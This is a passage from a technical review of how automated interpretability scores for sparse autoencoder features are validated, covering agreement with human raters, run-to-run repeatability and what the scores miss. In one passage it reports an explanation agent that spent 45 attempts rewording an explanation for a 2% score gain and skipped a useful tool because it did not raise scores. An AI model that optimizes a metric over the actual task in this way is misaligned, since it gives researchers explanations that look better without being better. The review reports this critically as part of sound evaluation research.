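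The Machine Interpretability Score is based on the same forced-choice task that people had done. A program uses DreamSim, a model of how similar images look to people, to compare each of the two candidate images with the reference images. A simple classifier turns the similarities into a probability of choosing the right image, and the score is that probability averaged over many draws. An earlier version of the work, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, reports that the score correlated strongly with the human data and ranked vision models in the same order.

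The vision score and example embedding use almost the same idea, but similarity works well for images and poorly for text. One plausible reason is that a strongly activating photograph usually shows the relevant pattern prominently, whereas a text feature may depend on one short word out of 32 tokens. Another is that DreamSim's developers trained it on human judgements of similarity, while Paulo and Belrose used a general-purpose embedding model.

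*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) reports correlations above 0.74 between people's judgements and computed measures, such as how clearly a set of images shares a theme. The measures often did better than the participants, and the researchers conclude that computation can be more reliable than people. This is believable for a single participant, whose answers are noisy, but it would not justify preferring a computed score that consistently disagrees with many people.

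### Why answers can match while scores differ

In the *C²R* user study, GPT-5-mini matched the three annotators' yes-or-no answers 97.8%, 96.7% and 97.6% of the time, but its feature scores correlated with theirs at only 0.74, 0.63 and 0.86.

Each annotator worked through 30 features. For each one, they read passages with the activating words highlighted, wrote their own explanation, and then picked which of 15 new passages should activate the feature. The match rate therefore depends on both the interpretation of the feature and the predictions made from it, which makes it more impressive than if everyone had started from the same explanation.

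The main cause of the gap is probably not that "no" is a much more common answer than "yes". In the example that *C²R* prints, the feature fires on words for round shapes, and 6 of the 15 test passages contain "round" or "circular". Two assessors who each picked 6 passages at random would match about 52% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by rescaling agreement so that chance is 0 and perfection is 1. For a match rate of 97.3%, it is

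(0.973 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.94

which is still excellent.

The correlations are lower because the features hardly differ from one another. A feature's score is the share of right answers out of 15, and the average in the paper is about 0.92 for most SAEs, or roughly one mistake per feature. A match rate of 97.3% leaves 12 mismatches in 450 answers. In each mismatch one side is right and the other wrong, so the two scores for that feature move apart by one answer. Suppose that the 12 mismatches fall on 12 different features and favor neither side. The average squared difference between the two scores is then 12/30, or 0.4. If both sets of scores have the same variance v, counted in answers, the correlation is

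r = 1 − 0.4 / (2v)

A correlation (r) of 0.74 implies a variance (v) of about 0.77, which is a standard deviation of 0.9 answers, or 6 percentage points. If the features had ranged from very poor to perfect, with a standard deviation of three answers, the same 12 mismatches would have given a correlation of 0.98.

A few answers can therefore determine the correlation. The first annotator had 10 mismatches and a correlation of 0.74, while the third had 11 mismatches and a correlation of 0.86. The study supports using GPT-5-mini to predict a person's answer about a passage, but gives weaker support for using it to rank features that are nearly all good.

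*C²R* scored five kinds of SAE with both GPT-5-mini and GPT-5, and the two models ranked them in the same order. But four of the five GPT-5-mini averages lie between 0.912 and 0.924, and a study of 30 features is far too small to show whether human raters would rank those four the same way.

### Ratings of what a feature does

The remaining study, *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), concerns a different kind of explanation. Its agent describes what activates a feature, what the feature makes the model write, and how the two are connected. For example, one feature responds to text about tourism and makes place names such as Malibu and Kauai more likely, so the connection is from tourism to particular destinations. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then grades how well the evidence supports the stated connection on a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 is the pass mark.

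Two researchers experienced with SAEs graded 40 features without seeing the model's grades or each other's. The model's grades had Spearman correlations of 0.81 and 0.78 with theirs, compared with 0.87 between the two researchers. On pass-or-fail decisions, the model agreed with each researcher about as often as they agreed with each other. It matched one on 38 features and the other on 37, and the researchers matched each other on 37.

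Liu and colleagues chose the 40 features to include low, middle and high grades. This is sensible for such a small sample, but a wide spread makes a high correlation easier to reach, as the arithmetic for *C²R* shows. They also had a second language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, regrade features from a set of 250, and its grades had a correlation of only 0.65 with DeepSeek's. The correlation was probably low because the agent had already improved its interpretations until 200 of the 250 features passed every test, which left little variation in the grades. It is less likely that the two language models agree less with each other than with people. However, they made different pass-or-fail decisions on about one feature in five, so the choice of grader matters near the threshold.

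These results provide little evidence about fuzzing or detection, because the researchers judged whether a connection was plausible given the evidence they had, rather than checking an explanation against new passages.

### Which rankings of methods survive

We can estimate how far chance might have moved each correlation. The usual method converts a correlation r to

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

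which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n features. For r = 0.84 and n = 56, z is 1.22 and the 95% interval runs from 0.95 to 1.49. Converted back, this is a correlation between 0.74 and 0.90. The intervals for Spearman correlations are about 3% wider on the z scale.

| Comparison with people | Features | Correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, Paulo and colleagues | 81 | 0.69 | 0.55 to 0.79 |
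| Simulation, same study | 81 | 0.60 | 0.43 to 0.73 |
| Detection, same study | 81 | 0.59 | 0.42 to 0.72 |
| Surprisal, same study | 81 | 0.34 | 0.12 to 0.52 |
| Embedding, same study | 81 | 0.32 | 0.10 to 0.51 |
| Fuzzing on Gemma, Mercorio and colleagues | 100 | 0.56 | 0.40 to 0.68 |
| Fuzzing on Llama, same study | 100 | 0.60 | 0.45 to 0.72 |
| Claude as intruder detector, Paulo and Belrose | 56 | 0.84 | 0.74 to 0.90 |
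| Fuzzing, same study | 56 | 0.69 | 0.52 to 0.81 |
| Detection, same study | 56 | 0.50 | 0.27 to 0.67 |
| Example embedding, same study | 56 | 0.48 | 0.25 to 0.66 |
| GPT-5-mini and first annotator, *C²R* | 30 | 0.74 | 0.52 to 0.87 |
| Functional grade and first researcher, Liu and colleagues | 40 | 0.81 | 0.66 to 0.90 |

We can't tell from overlapping intervals whether one method beats another, because the methods in each study scored the same features. If two methods tend to be wrong about the same features, a small gap between them can still be meaningful. Williams's test accounts for this if we know how strongly the methods' scores correlate with each other. Paulo and Belrose give those correlations for their 56 features. For the 81 explanations, we can reasonably substitute the correlations that Paulo and colleagues found across 800 other explanations.

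Among the 81 explanations, the order of the top three methods is uncertain. Fuzzing is ahead of simulation and detection (p ≈ 0.1 for each), which are practically tied. All three are ahead of surprisal and embedding, with p-values of about 0.03 or less. On the 56 features, Claude is clearly ahead of fuzzing (p ≈ 0.01), though Claude did the same task as the people. Fuzzing is also ahead of detection on these features (p ≈ 0.02), but there is no clear difference between detection and example embedding.

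Fuzzing did better than detection in both studies, so the difference is probably real for the kind of judgement these people made. In the intruder task at least, they saw marked tokens, as a fuzzing scorer does and a detection scorer does not. This evidence is not a good reason to drop detection if the main concern is whether an explanation gets the context right.

These results provide no evidence that simulation is worth its extra cost. Even all-at-once simulation costs about five times as much as fuzzing, and its scores correlated no better with human judgement. The simulator was Llama 3.1 70B, and a stronger model might do better.

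A larger study could settle some of these questions for little money. If fuzzing's true lead over simulation is 0.09, an 80% chance of detecting it would require roughly 260 features, about three times as many as Paulo and colleagues had. With the same number of passages per feature, people would need to make about 2,250 ratings. At 30 seconds each, that is 19 hours of work, or less than $300 at $15 an hour.

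## How repeatable automated scores are

Every correlation between automated and human scores in those studies used a single set of automated scores. A second run with other passages, and perhaps other explanations, could have given different correlations.

### The intraclass correlation

The usual measure of repeatability is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

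ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

Here σ²_between is the variance of the features' long-run scores, and σ²_within is the variance of one feature's score from run to run. The ICC is 1 when each feature gets the same score in every run, and 0 when the differences between features in any one run are all noise.

Suppose we score three features once, and then again with either a steady or an unsteady method.

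| Feature | First run | Second run, steady | Second run, unsteady |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postponement | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| Food | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Muddled | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

With two runs, σ²_within is half the squared difference between a feature's scores, averaged over the features. For the unsteady method, that is (0.020 + 0.005 + 0.005)/3 = 0.010. The features' average scores are 0.80, 0.75 and 0.55, with a variance of 0.0175. That variance includes noise equal to half of σ²_within, and subtracting it leaves 0.0125 for σ²_between. The ICC is therefore 0.0125/(0.0125 + 0.010), or 0.56, compared with 0.99 for the steady method. The average score is 0.70 in every run, so it doesn't show which method is better.

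By a common guideline, an ICC below 0.5 is poor, 0.5 to 0.75 is moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 is good and above 0.9 is excellent. The same amount of noise gives a lower ICC when the features are about equally good. An estimate can be slightly negative if the features' average scores differ less than expected from noise alone.

### Changing one part of the pipeline at a time

van der Ben and colleagues measured ICCs for features of Pythia-160M, a small research model, and Apertus-8B, a multilingual model from Switzerland. They used simulation, detection, fuzzing and a fourth score called purity. For purity, a language model rates how clearly each passage expresses the explanation, and the score is high if the feature fires most strongly on the passages that express it.

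They varied four things separately, with Gemini Flash as the scorer throughout:

- the corpus: the Pile (the SAEs' training text), C4 (web text), Wikipedia or computer code
- the random draw: five draws of 10 passages from each feature's 100 strongest, each with a new explanation
- the explainer: Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini
- the wording: the original explanation or one of three paraphrases

| What changed | Model | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
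|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Pythia | 0.028 | 0.151 | 0.076 | 0.122 |
| Corpus | Apertus | 0.155 | 0.414 | 0.018 | 0.110 |
| Draw | Pythia | −0.021 | 0.178 | 0.349 | −0.010 |
| Draw | Apertus | −0.049 | 0.071 | 0.162 | −0.078 |
| Explainer | Pythia | 0.568 | 0.747 | 0.295 | 0.480 |
| Explainer | Apertus | 0.435 | 0.846 | 0.129 | 0.289 |
| Wording | Pythia | 0.860 | 0.824 | 0.240 | 0.650 |
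| Wording | Apertus | 0.930 | 0.926 | 0.267 | 0.849 |

Detection scores hardly depend on an explanation's wording but depend heavily on the draw, with ICCs of only 0.178 and 0.071. Fuzzing scores were more repeatable than detection scores under a new draw but less repeatable under every other change, and even a paraphrase changed them.

Gemini Flash also wrote the paraphrases, which may have made them unusually easy for it to recognize as equivalent. But when GPT-4o-mini wrote them instead, the ICC for detection on Pythia was 0.868, so the choice of paraphraser doesn't seem to have mattered much.

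A low ICC between corpora can come from a change in the feature's behavior rather than a fault in the scoring. One Pythia feature seemed to respond to descriptions of products and services on the Pile, but to disclosures and directives on Wikipedia, and its simulation score fell from 0.813 to 0.444. The feature may behave differently on the two kinds of text, as neuron 221 did. But van der Ben and colleagues also found poor repeatability between the Pile and C4, which are both general web text.

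New draws also changed which features scored highest. For detection, the top ten Pythia features from any two draws had fewer than one feature in common on average. After a paraphrase, about nine of the top ten stayed the same.

Researchers can't spot unstable scores by checking whether the explanations have changed. For one Pythia feature, all five draws led to nearly the same explanation, about algebraic equations and variables. Its simulation scores ranged from −0.177 to 0.729, while its detection score was 0.650 every time.

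### Why the ICCs were so low

Part of the reason is that the detection test was coarse. It used 10 activating and 10 non-activating passages, so each answer moved the score by 0.05. Within one draw, the standard deviation across features was also about 0.05. Features therefore typically differed by about one answer, so there was very little difference between them for a second draw to reproduce.

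More passages would probably help. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the repeatability of an average over m runs from the repeatability R of one run:

R_m = mR / (1 + (m − 1)R)

For detection on Pythia, averaging ten runs would raise the ICC from 0.178 to about 0.68, and reaching 0.75 would take 14 runs. On Apertus, reaching 0.75 would take about 40. If most of the noise comes from the choice of test passages, one run with 200 passages, as in the experiments by Paulo and colleagues, should be about as reliable as the average of ten runs with 20 passages each.

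The average simulation score on Pythia was 0.522 in one draw and −0.124 in another. van der Ben and colleagues attribute the difference to the test passages, but the effects of unlucky passages on individual features should mostly cancel out. With 239 features and a standard deviation of about 0.3, chance should move the average by only about 0.02, so something must have changed for all the features at once. They also describe the score as token by token, but in the prompt they print, the model is told to give one number per text, so the result may not apply to ordinary simulation.

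A shift like this also distorts the one-way ICC, which van der Ben and colleagues used for draws. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, warn that this form is misleading when whole runs differ systematically. A "consistency" ICC ignores any shift that all features share. Estimated from the published averages, spreads and ICCs, it is roughly 0.12 for simulation on Pythia and 0.04 on Apertus, so the scores would still be very unrepeatable without the shift.

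Papers should state which form of the intraclass correlation coefficient they use, especially since there is no agreed choice. Qin, Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing test–retest reliability of patient-reported outcome measures using intraclass correlation coefficients*, found no consensus on the best formula even in medicine, where repeated tests are routine.

### Pipeline choices and SAE architecture

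van der Ben and colleagues also compared three SAE designs: a standard one, a Matryoshka one, and BatchTopK, which keeps the largest activations across a batch of tokens. They then estimated how much of the variance in scores came from the design and how much from each pipeline choice.

| Score | Model | Corpus | Draw | Explainer | Wording | SAE design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Pythia | 38% | 50% | 5% | 4% | 2% |
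| Simulation | Apertus | 39% | 47% | 5% | 5% | 3% |
| Detection | Pythia | 60% | 20% | 11% | 8% | 1% |
| Detection | Apertus | 46% | 17% | 9% | 13% | 15% |
| Fuzzing | Pythia | 48% | 11% | 11% | 29% | 0% |
| Fuzzing | Apertus | 29% | 8% | 6% | 57% | 0% |
| Purity | Pythia | 24% | 63% | 7% | 7% | 0% |
| Purity | Apertus | 23% | 62% | 9% | 5% | 1% |

The paper's prose gives somewhat different percentages for a few of these, but the pattern is the same. Pipeline choices mattered more than SAE design because new passages changed individual scores a lot, while the three designs had similar averages. The ranking of the designs also depended on which score was used. On Pythia, the standard SAE scored 0.44 standard deviations higher than the Matryoshka SAE on simulation, but the two were practically tied on fuzzing.

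This comparison seems to understate the effect of SAE design relative to that of the pipeline choices, though. Nobody can match the features of one SAE with those of another, so a difference in design can only appear as a difference between averages. The pipeline choices were tested on the same features, so every change in an individual score counts, even if the changes cancel out in the average. The averages seem to vary much less than the individual scores. For detection on Pythia, they ranged from 0.655 to 0.688 across corpora, from 0.611 to 0.629 across draws and from 0.657 to 0.678 across designs.

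Averages from different setups can still mislead. In the comparison of designs on Apertus, the BatchTopK SAE averaged 0.700 on detection, and the other two SAEs averaged about 0.62. But the BatchTopK SAE averaged only 0.617 in the experiment on explainers, with the same corpus, explainer and scorer. The two experiments may have sampled different features, and the gap between designs could have a similar cause.

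The study covers one scorer, one layer of each model and between 100 and 267 features per condition. Van der Ben and colleagues call the variance estimates approximate because they did not test every combination of choices. They do not claim the result holds for other scorers, layers or designs.

### Rerunning the SAEBench score

Chanin measured how much SAEBench's automated interpretability score varies between runs on the same SAE. Across five runs on a Gemma 2 2B SAE with 65,000 features, the mean score was 0.839 and the standard deviation was 0.004. Each run used a different random seed and a fresh sample of 1,000 features.

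From this we can work out how far apart two SAEs' scores must be before the gap means anything. If each score has a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two has a standard deviation of σ√2. For a known σ, we would multiply by 1.96 to get the usual 95% threshold. But five runs give only a rough estimate of σ, so the right multiplier is 2.78, from the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom:

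2.78 × √2 × 0.004 ≈ 0.016

A gap of 0.01 between two single runs is therefore weak evidence that one SAE scores higher. A narrower SAE for the same layer, with 16,000 features, averaged 0.820, or 0.019 lower. Single runs of the two SAEs would differ by more than the threshold about three times in four.

Averaging five runs of each SAE would lower the threshold to about 0.006, according to Chanin's formula for repeated runs. The extra runs would cost little, since Chanin spent about $30 on language-model calls to rerun this score on four SAEs.

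### Telling similar SAEs apart

Training the same SAE design again gives a different SAE, so a reliable score difference between two SAEs doesn't show that one design is better. To measure this effect, Chanin took four variants of a Matryoshka SAE that differed in one setting, trained each three times with different random seeds, and scored them repeatedly during training.

The variant accounted for only 16% of the variance in the automated score, the training seed for 11%, and changes between checkpoints of the same training run for 72%. In a simulation with pure noise, the variants' share rarely exceeded 10%, so the score probably carries some signal about the variant, but it is weak. Two different variants scored highest across the three seeds, while ranking the four variants by reconstruction error gave the same order every time.

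Some of the 72% reflects real change, since the SAEs were still improving as they trained. But the score was also fairly poor at distinguishing four SAEs that Chanin had deliberately made very different. Their average scores varied only 1.8 times as much as a single SAE's scores did between checkpoints, compared with 14.2 times for reconstruction error.

If the variation is roughly bell-shaped, comparing two of the SAEs at one checkpoint would rank them correctly about five times in six at a ratio of 1.8, so Chanin exaggerates a little in likening the choice at such ratios to a coin flip. But if a researcher trains each of several close variants once and reports the best score, the top variant may well have scored best by luck.

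### How an average can be stable when its features are not

The SAEBench score, an average over features, repeats to within 0.004, while the detection scores that van der Ben and colleagues measured for single features hardly repeat at all. Both results can hold because averaging over n features reduces the standard deviation of independent noise from σ to σ/√n, as it does for human ratings.

In the Apertus detection experiment, the average score was stable across draws, but the scores of single features were not. The averages of the five draws were between 0.599 and 0.604. For single features, the ICC was 0.071, and the standard deviation across features within a draw was about 0.049. Splitting that variance according to the ICC gives a standard deviation of 0.013 for the features' long-run scores and 0.047 for the noise. A new draw therefore changed a feature's score far more than the features'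 long-run scores differed from each other. Averaging over 159 features reduced the noise to 0.047/√159, or about 0.004.

We can also roughly estimate how repeatable the scores of single features are in SAEBench. Chanin repeated the reruns with the same 1,000 features each time, which removes the variation from sampling different features. Over four SAEs, this roughly halved the variance of the average score. The remaining half is noise in the features' own scores, so the ICC for single features would be about 0.5. With so few runs, the data are consistent with any value from 0 to 0.8.

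| Use | What has to be stable |
|---|---|
| Comparing two SAEs with the same pipeline | The average |
| Following one SAE through training | The average |
| Choosing the ten clearest features to study | Each feature's score |
| Discarding features or explanations below a cutoff | Each feature's score |
| Showing a score next to a feature on a website | Each feature's score |

Averaging reduces only noise that is independent from feature to feature. A stricter scorer or an easier corpus shifts all the scores together, so averaging over more features doesn't reduce the shift. The rerun threshold of 0.016 therefore doesn't apply when comparing scores from two papers with different pipelines.

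### How noise limits agreement with people

Unrepeatable scores can't agree closely with anything, including perfect human judgement. Statisticians call this attenuation. Suppose that a feature's score is its long-run score plus random noise, and that R is the repeatability of the score, as measured by the ICC. If the long-run scores have a correlation of ρ with the human standard, the expected correlation for a single run is

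r = ρ√R

Since ρ can't exceed 1, r can't be expected to exceed √R. Noise in the automated scores increases their variance but not their covariance with the human ratings. Noise in the human ratings lowers the limit further.

| Score | What changed | Highest expected correlation, Pythia | Highest expected correlation, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Draw | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| Detection | Wording | 0.91 | 0.96 |
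| Fuzzing | Draw | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| Fuzzing | Wording | 0.49 | 0.52 |

Yet fuzzing scores correlated at 0.69 with human ratings in the study by Paulo and colleagues, which would require a repeatability of at least 0.48. Chance might explain part of the conflict, since the 95% interval for that correlation goes down to 0.55, which would require a repeatability of only 0.30. Differences between the setups probably explain more.

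The people in that study rated particular explanations, so the scores were partly meant to measure differences between explanations. In the experiment with new draws, each draw had its own explanation, so those differences counted as noise. The ICC for draws is therefore not quite the right R for the human study.

The two versions of fuzzing also differed in difficulty. Paulo and colleagues reported a median fuzzing score of 0.76 with their usual setup, which showed the explainer 40 examples. van der Ben and colleagues showed the explainer at most ten, and they describe fuzzing as a test within activating passages, where wrong markers are harder to spot. Their average fuzzing scores were between 0.53 and 0.57 on Pythia and mostly about 0.52 on Apertus, where 0.5 is the score for guessing. If the scorer was close to guessing on nearly every feature, there were few real differences between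 features' scores for a repeat run to reproduce.

Fuzzing can probably be repeatable enough to track human judgement, but a researcher can't assume that a new implementation will be. Rerunning fuzzing on the 81 explanations that people rated would settle much of this question and cost very little.

### A stability check and a reporting checklist

van der Ben and colleagues propose that researchers test the repeatability of their scores before drawing conclusions from them. The researcher picks one factor, by default the random draw because it is the cheapest to repeat, and runs the evaluation several times with only that factor changed. The scores pass if they meet two conditions:

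- The ICC is at least 0.5.
- The overlap between the top features of different runs is at least twice what chance would give.

The overlap between two lists of k top features is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If there are N features in all, the overlap expected by chance is about k/(2N − k).

The overlap condition is too lenient. With 250 features and lists of ten, twice the chance value is still an average of less than one top feature shared between two runs. Detection on Pythia met this condition under new draws, with 2.09 times the chance value, although its ICC was far too low. Anyone who wants to study the ten best features should require most of them to reappear. For comparing averages, reruns like Chanin's are more relevant than either condition.

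The accompanying checklist covers what a paper should report:

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Corpus | Its name, size and kind of text |
| Sampling | How many activating examples, and how the researchers chose them |
| Draws | How many independent draws, with a single draw acknowledged as a limitation |
| Explainer | The model's name and version |
| Stability | The ICC, the overlap of top features, or both |

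This list should also include the scorer, the number of test passages, and the source of the non-activating passages. The scorer may be missing because the study never varied it, but Paulo and colleagues got lower fuzzing scores with a smaller one.

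## What automated scores miss and what they reward wrongly

Rerunning a scorer doesn't reveal errors it makes every time, such as scoring long explanations too low. To find these errors, researchers need an outside check, such as reading the explanations closely or testing the scorer on features that should score badly.

### Explanations that failed a manual check

In a LessWrong post about a project from late 2025, Parkhamchuk and Payne report comparing Delphi's explanations by hand with human-written ones for the first 50 features of a 16,000-feature SAE for Gemma 2 2B. They wanted an explanation to cover most of the feature's activations in one or two sentences, hold up on edge cases, have clear boundaries and mention any clear effect on the model's output. Nineteen of Delphi's 50 explanations (38%) failed.

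| Failure | Explanations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 | Long lists of tokens that missed a pattern involving paragraph breaks |
| Describes only the input of a feature that is really about the output | 7 | A feature that anticipates a word related to applications |
| Factually wrong | 2 | "Short substrings", for a feature that fires on tokens ending in "u" |
| Unclear or too long | 3 | 89 words listing weekdays and times, for a feature about times in event announcements |

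With only 50 features, the true failure rate could be from about 26% to 52%. The rate also depends on the standard used. Delphi's explainer receives only text on which the feature fires, so its explanations had little chance of meeting the requirement about output. Without the seven failures on that requirement, the rate would be 24%.

A rater who saw the same passages as the explainer would probably have caught the five explanations that were wrong or hard to read. The "u" is easy to spot once someone highlights the tokens, and an 89-word explanation is obviously too long. Explanations that are too broad or too narrow are harder to catch, because the rater also needs to see weak activations and similar passages where the feature doesn't fire.

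### Experts, an agent and Delphi

Parkhamchuk and Payne then built an agent to avoid these failures. It could fetch examples from any part of a feature's activation range, write sentences to test a hypothesis, amplify the feature to see what the model wrote, and score its own explanations. For instance, to test whether a feature was about recorded evidence, it could write sentences about music videos and check whether the word "video" alone triggered the feature.

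Experts in mechanistic interpretability also wrote explanations, using Neuronpedia to test prompts and amplify features. Claude Haiku 4.5, which had written the automated explanations, scored all three sets on 27 features.

| Source of the explanations | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average | Best on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% | 1 feature |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% | 13 features |
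| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% | 13 features |

The post's summary compares the experts' score on detection alone (58%) with averages over three tests for the agent (82%) and Delphi (84%). On the same measures, the experts were 27 points behind Delphi on detection and 16 points behind on average.

Explanations written by people can score well. The person who explained 100 features for Paulo and colleagues did as well on fuzzing as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The experts' explanations, unlike that person's, included edge cases, boundaries and effects on the output. They lost almost nothing on embedding scoring, which compares general meaning, but lost a lot on the two tests in which a language model has to apply the explanation as a rule.

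### The "so far" feature

One of the 27 features fires on the phrase "so far". Delphi's explanation gave just that phrase and scored 97.5% on detection. The experts wrote that the feature fires on "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and on "to" in "to date", but their explanation scored 59%.

Suppose the test had 100 activating and 100 non-activating passages. With Delphi's explanation, the scorer made 5 mistakes. Even if all five were passages with "thus far" or "to date", adding those phrases to the explanation could raise the score by only 2.5 points.

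The experts' explanation also covers "so far", so applying it literally should have worked about as well as applying Delphi's, but the scorer made 82 mistakes. It may have rejected most of the activating passages, or accepted most of the others because they contained the word "to". Either way, the mistakes probably came from how the scorer used the explanation, and a person with the same explanation and passages would have made few.

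Another expert explanation, about grammatical words used in nonstandard ways, scored 30.5% on detection and 26.5% on fuzzing, although it had held up when tested by hand. An uninformative explanation would score about 50%, so the scorer must have consistently misapplied this one.

### Whether the features or the scorer set the limit

Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest that the features themselves may limit the scores. If a feature has several meanings, or fails to fire on some cases it should cover, no short explanation will predict it well. They grouped the 27 features by how much of each feature's total activation falls on its most common token. The scores below are averages over the three tests.

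| Share on the most common token | Features | Experts | Agent | Delphi | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 5 | 70.0% | 91.6% | 89.5% | 91.6% |
| 20–50% | 12 | 70.2% | 83.1% | 87.2% | 89.3% |
| 10–20% | 5 | 67.0% | 75.6% | 77.6% | 79.0% |
| Under 10% | 5 | 59.5% | 74.2% | 76.2% | 76.7% |

A ceiling of this kind could explain why the agent did no better than Delphi, and why both did worse on features that fire on many different tokens. The agent's scores also had a correlation of 0.81 with Delphi's. But a ceiling can't explain the experts' low scores, because the experts were about 20 points behind Delphi even on features that fire mostly on one token, where high scores were clearly possible.

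Delphi's scores don't seem to be the highest possible either. A simple script that tried several styles of explanation and kept the highest-scoring one did better than both Delphi and the agent. Some of that gain may have been luck, since scores vary between runs and the script kept the highest.

The other reading is that the scorer gives lower scores to careful explanations. Parkhamchuk and Payne report that more than 98% of activations lie below the top range and are much noisier than those in it. An explanation that accounts for them needs qualifications, which make it harder for the scorer to apply. This reading fits the "so far" feature well.

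However, nobody has shown that the experts' explanations were better overall. The main evidence is that the explanations met the study's own criteria, and no one asked other people to use them to sort passages. Rescoring them with a stronger model than Claude Haiku 4.5 would also help show whether the difficulty is specific to that scorer.

We can be more confident that an agent shouldn't optimize these scores. On one feature, the agent tested four theories and then spent 45 attempts rewording its explanation, trying to get a 2% gain. It also rarely used its tool for amplifying features, because the results didn't raise its detection or fuzzing scores.

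### Features best described by their effect

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that activates on text about business and financial competition but makes the model write about war when amplified. Neither observation describes the feature well on its own, but together they suggest that it represents war in a social or business sense, as in "trade war" or "bidding war".

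They generated descriptions from three kinds of evidence. The usual kind was text that activates the feature. Another was the set of tokens that the feature's direction d promotes, which they computed with a single matrix multiplication:

w = U · LayerNorm(d)

Here U is the matrix that turns the model's final activity into a score for every token in its vocabulary, LayerNorm is the rescaling the model applies just before that, and w lists the resulting scores. For the third kind, they amplified the feature on 32 random prompts and recorded which tokens' scores changed most.

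To test a description against inputs, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if the first group had the higher average activation. For the output test, the model containing the feature continued three open-ended prompts with either that feature or one of two random features amplified. A judge, GPT-4o mini, then had to pick the set of texts that matched the description, with a one-in-three chance of guessing right.

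In the output test on features from one group of Gemma 2 SAEs, the judge picked the right texts for 49% of descriptions based on activating text, 57% of those based on promoted tokens, and 55% of those based on amplification. The test is fairly easy, since the judge only has to tell the feature from two random ones, so 49% is a poor result for activating text, the usual basis for descriptions. Descriptions based on activating text usually did better on the input test, and combining the sources generally worked best on both tests.

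Detection and fuzzing can't show when an explanation leaves out what a feature does. For one of Parkhamchuk and Payne's features, the experts wrote that it anticipates a next token related to applications. Their explanation scored 55% on detection, while Delphi's description of the input scored 85.5%. Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that about 15% of features are of this kind and say that all current automated methods explain them wrongly. That claim seems too strong, because Delphi's explanation did predict when the feature fires but left out what the feature does, which intervention scoring is designed to test.

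A human rater who saw only the same passages would probably have missed the effect too. Marks and colleagues also showed their raters the tokens whose probability changed most when a feature was removed, so those raters would have had a good chance of noticing it.

### Whether higher scores predict better steering

One reason to want interpretable features is steering, which means changing what a model writes by adding a feature's direction to its activity:

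x′ = x + αmd

In this formula, x is the original activity, d is the feature's direction, m is a typical scale for the feature, such as its maximum activation, and α sets the strength. Wang and colleagues tested whether SAEs with higher automated scores are better for steering, using 90 SAEs across three language models, five designs and six levels of sparsity.

Each SAE was given its SAEBench interpretability score, and 100 of its features were then used for steering. A language model graded the resulting text from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The steering score was the harmonic mean of the three grades, which is low if any one of them is low.

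They compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of SAEs that both scores put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It was 0.298 (95% interval 0.16 to 0.42). Ignoring ties, this means the SAE with the higher automated score was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

The association varied across SAEs. Among those with about 50 active features per token, τ was 0.54. At around 520 and 820, it was slightly negative, though not clearly different from zero. The 15 SAEs at each level came from three language models, so differences between the models may have contributed to these results. Within a single model, τ was between 0.22 and 0.46.

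Many features have little effect when amplified, so Wang and colleagues also selected features by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. This improved steering scores by about 53% over the best earlier selection method. After this selection, the association between steering scores and interpretability fell to about zero.

Noise in the automated scores would weaken any association, but it probably isn't the whole explanation, since the scores were no noisier after the selection. Choosing the best steering features from every SAE may also have made the SAEs more alike. The more basic reason is that the automated score measures when a feature fires, while steering depends on what its direction does. Judging whether a feature steers well requires looking at steered text, so human raters would have the same difficulty if they read only activating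 passages.

### Features that don't fire when they should

The postponement feature might fail to fire on postponed football matches, as in the earlier example of absorption. The explanation "events moved to a later date" would still get a high detection score, because random non-activating passages would rarely mention a postponed match.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) developed a test for this problem in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. Sensitivity is how reliably a feature fires on text that resembles its activating examples. For each feature, they gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 short activating passages, mostly those with the strongest activations, and asked it to write ten new texts of the same kind. The sensitivity score is the share of new texts on which the feature fires. GPT-4.1-mini gets no written explanation of the feature, so a bad explanation can't lower the score.

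One study sampled 10,000 features from an SAE for Gemma 2 2B with about a million features. It kept only 2,061 after removing those that were too rare or that often failed to fire on shortened versions of their own examples. Sensitivity had a correlation of only 0.24 with SAEBench's automated interpretability score. Of 1,347 features with an automated score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less.

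With only ten texts per feature, some low scores could be due to chance. If all 1,347 features fired on 80% of suitable texts in the long run, and the texts were independent, about 44 would score 0.5 or less by chance. We would expect almost none to score 0.2 or less, so the 23 that did are much better evidence of a real problem.

The study found poor sensitivity in only 82 of 1,347 features (6%), although Parkhamchuk and Payne cite it as finding that most interpretable features have poor sensitivity. The share across the whole SAE might be higher, because the filtering removed nearly four-fifths of the features and probably favored simple ones.

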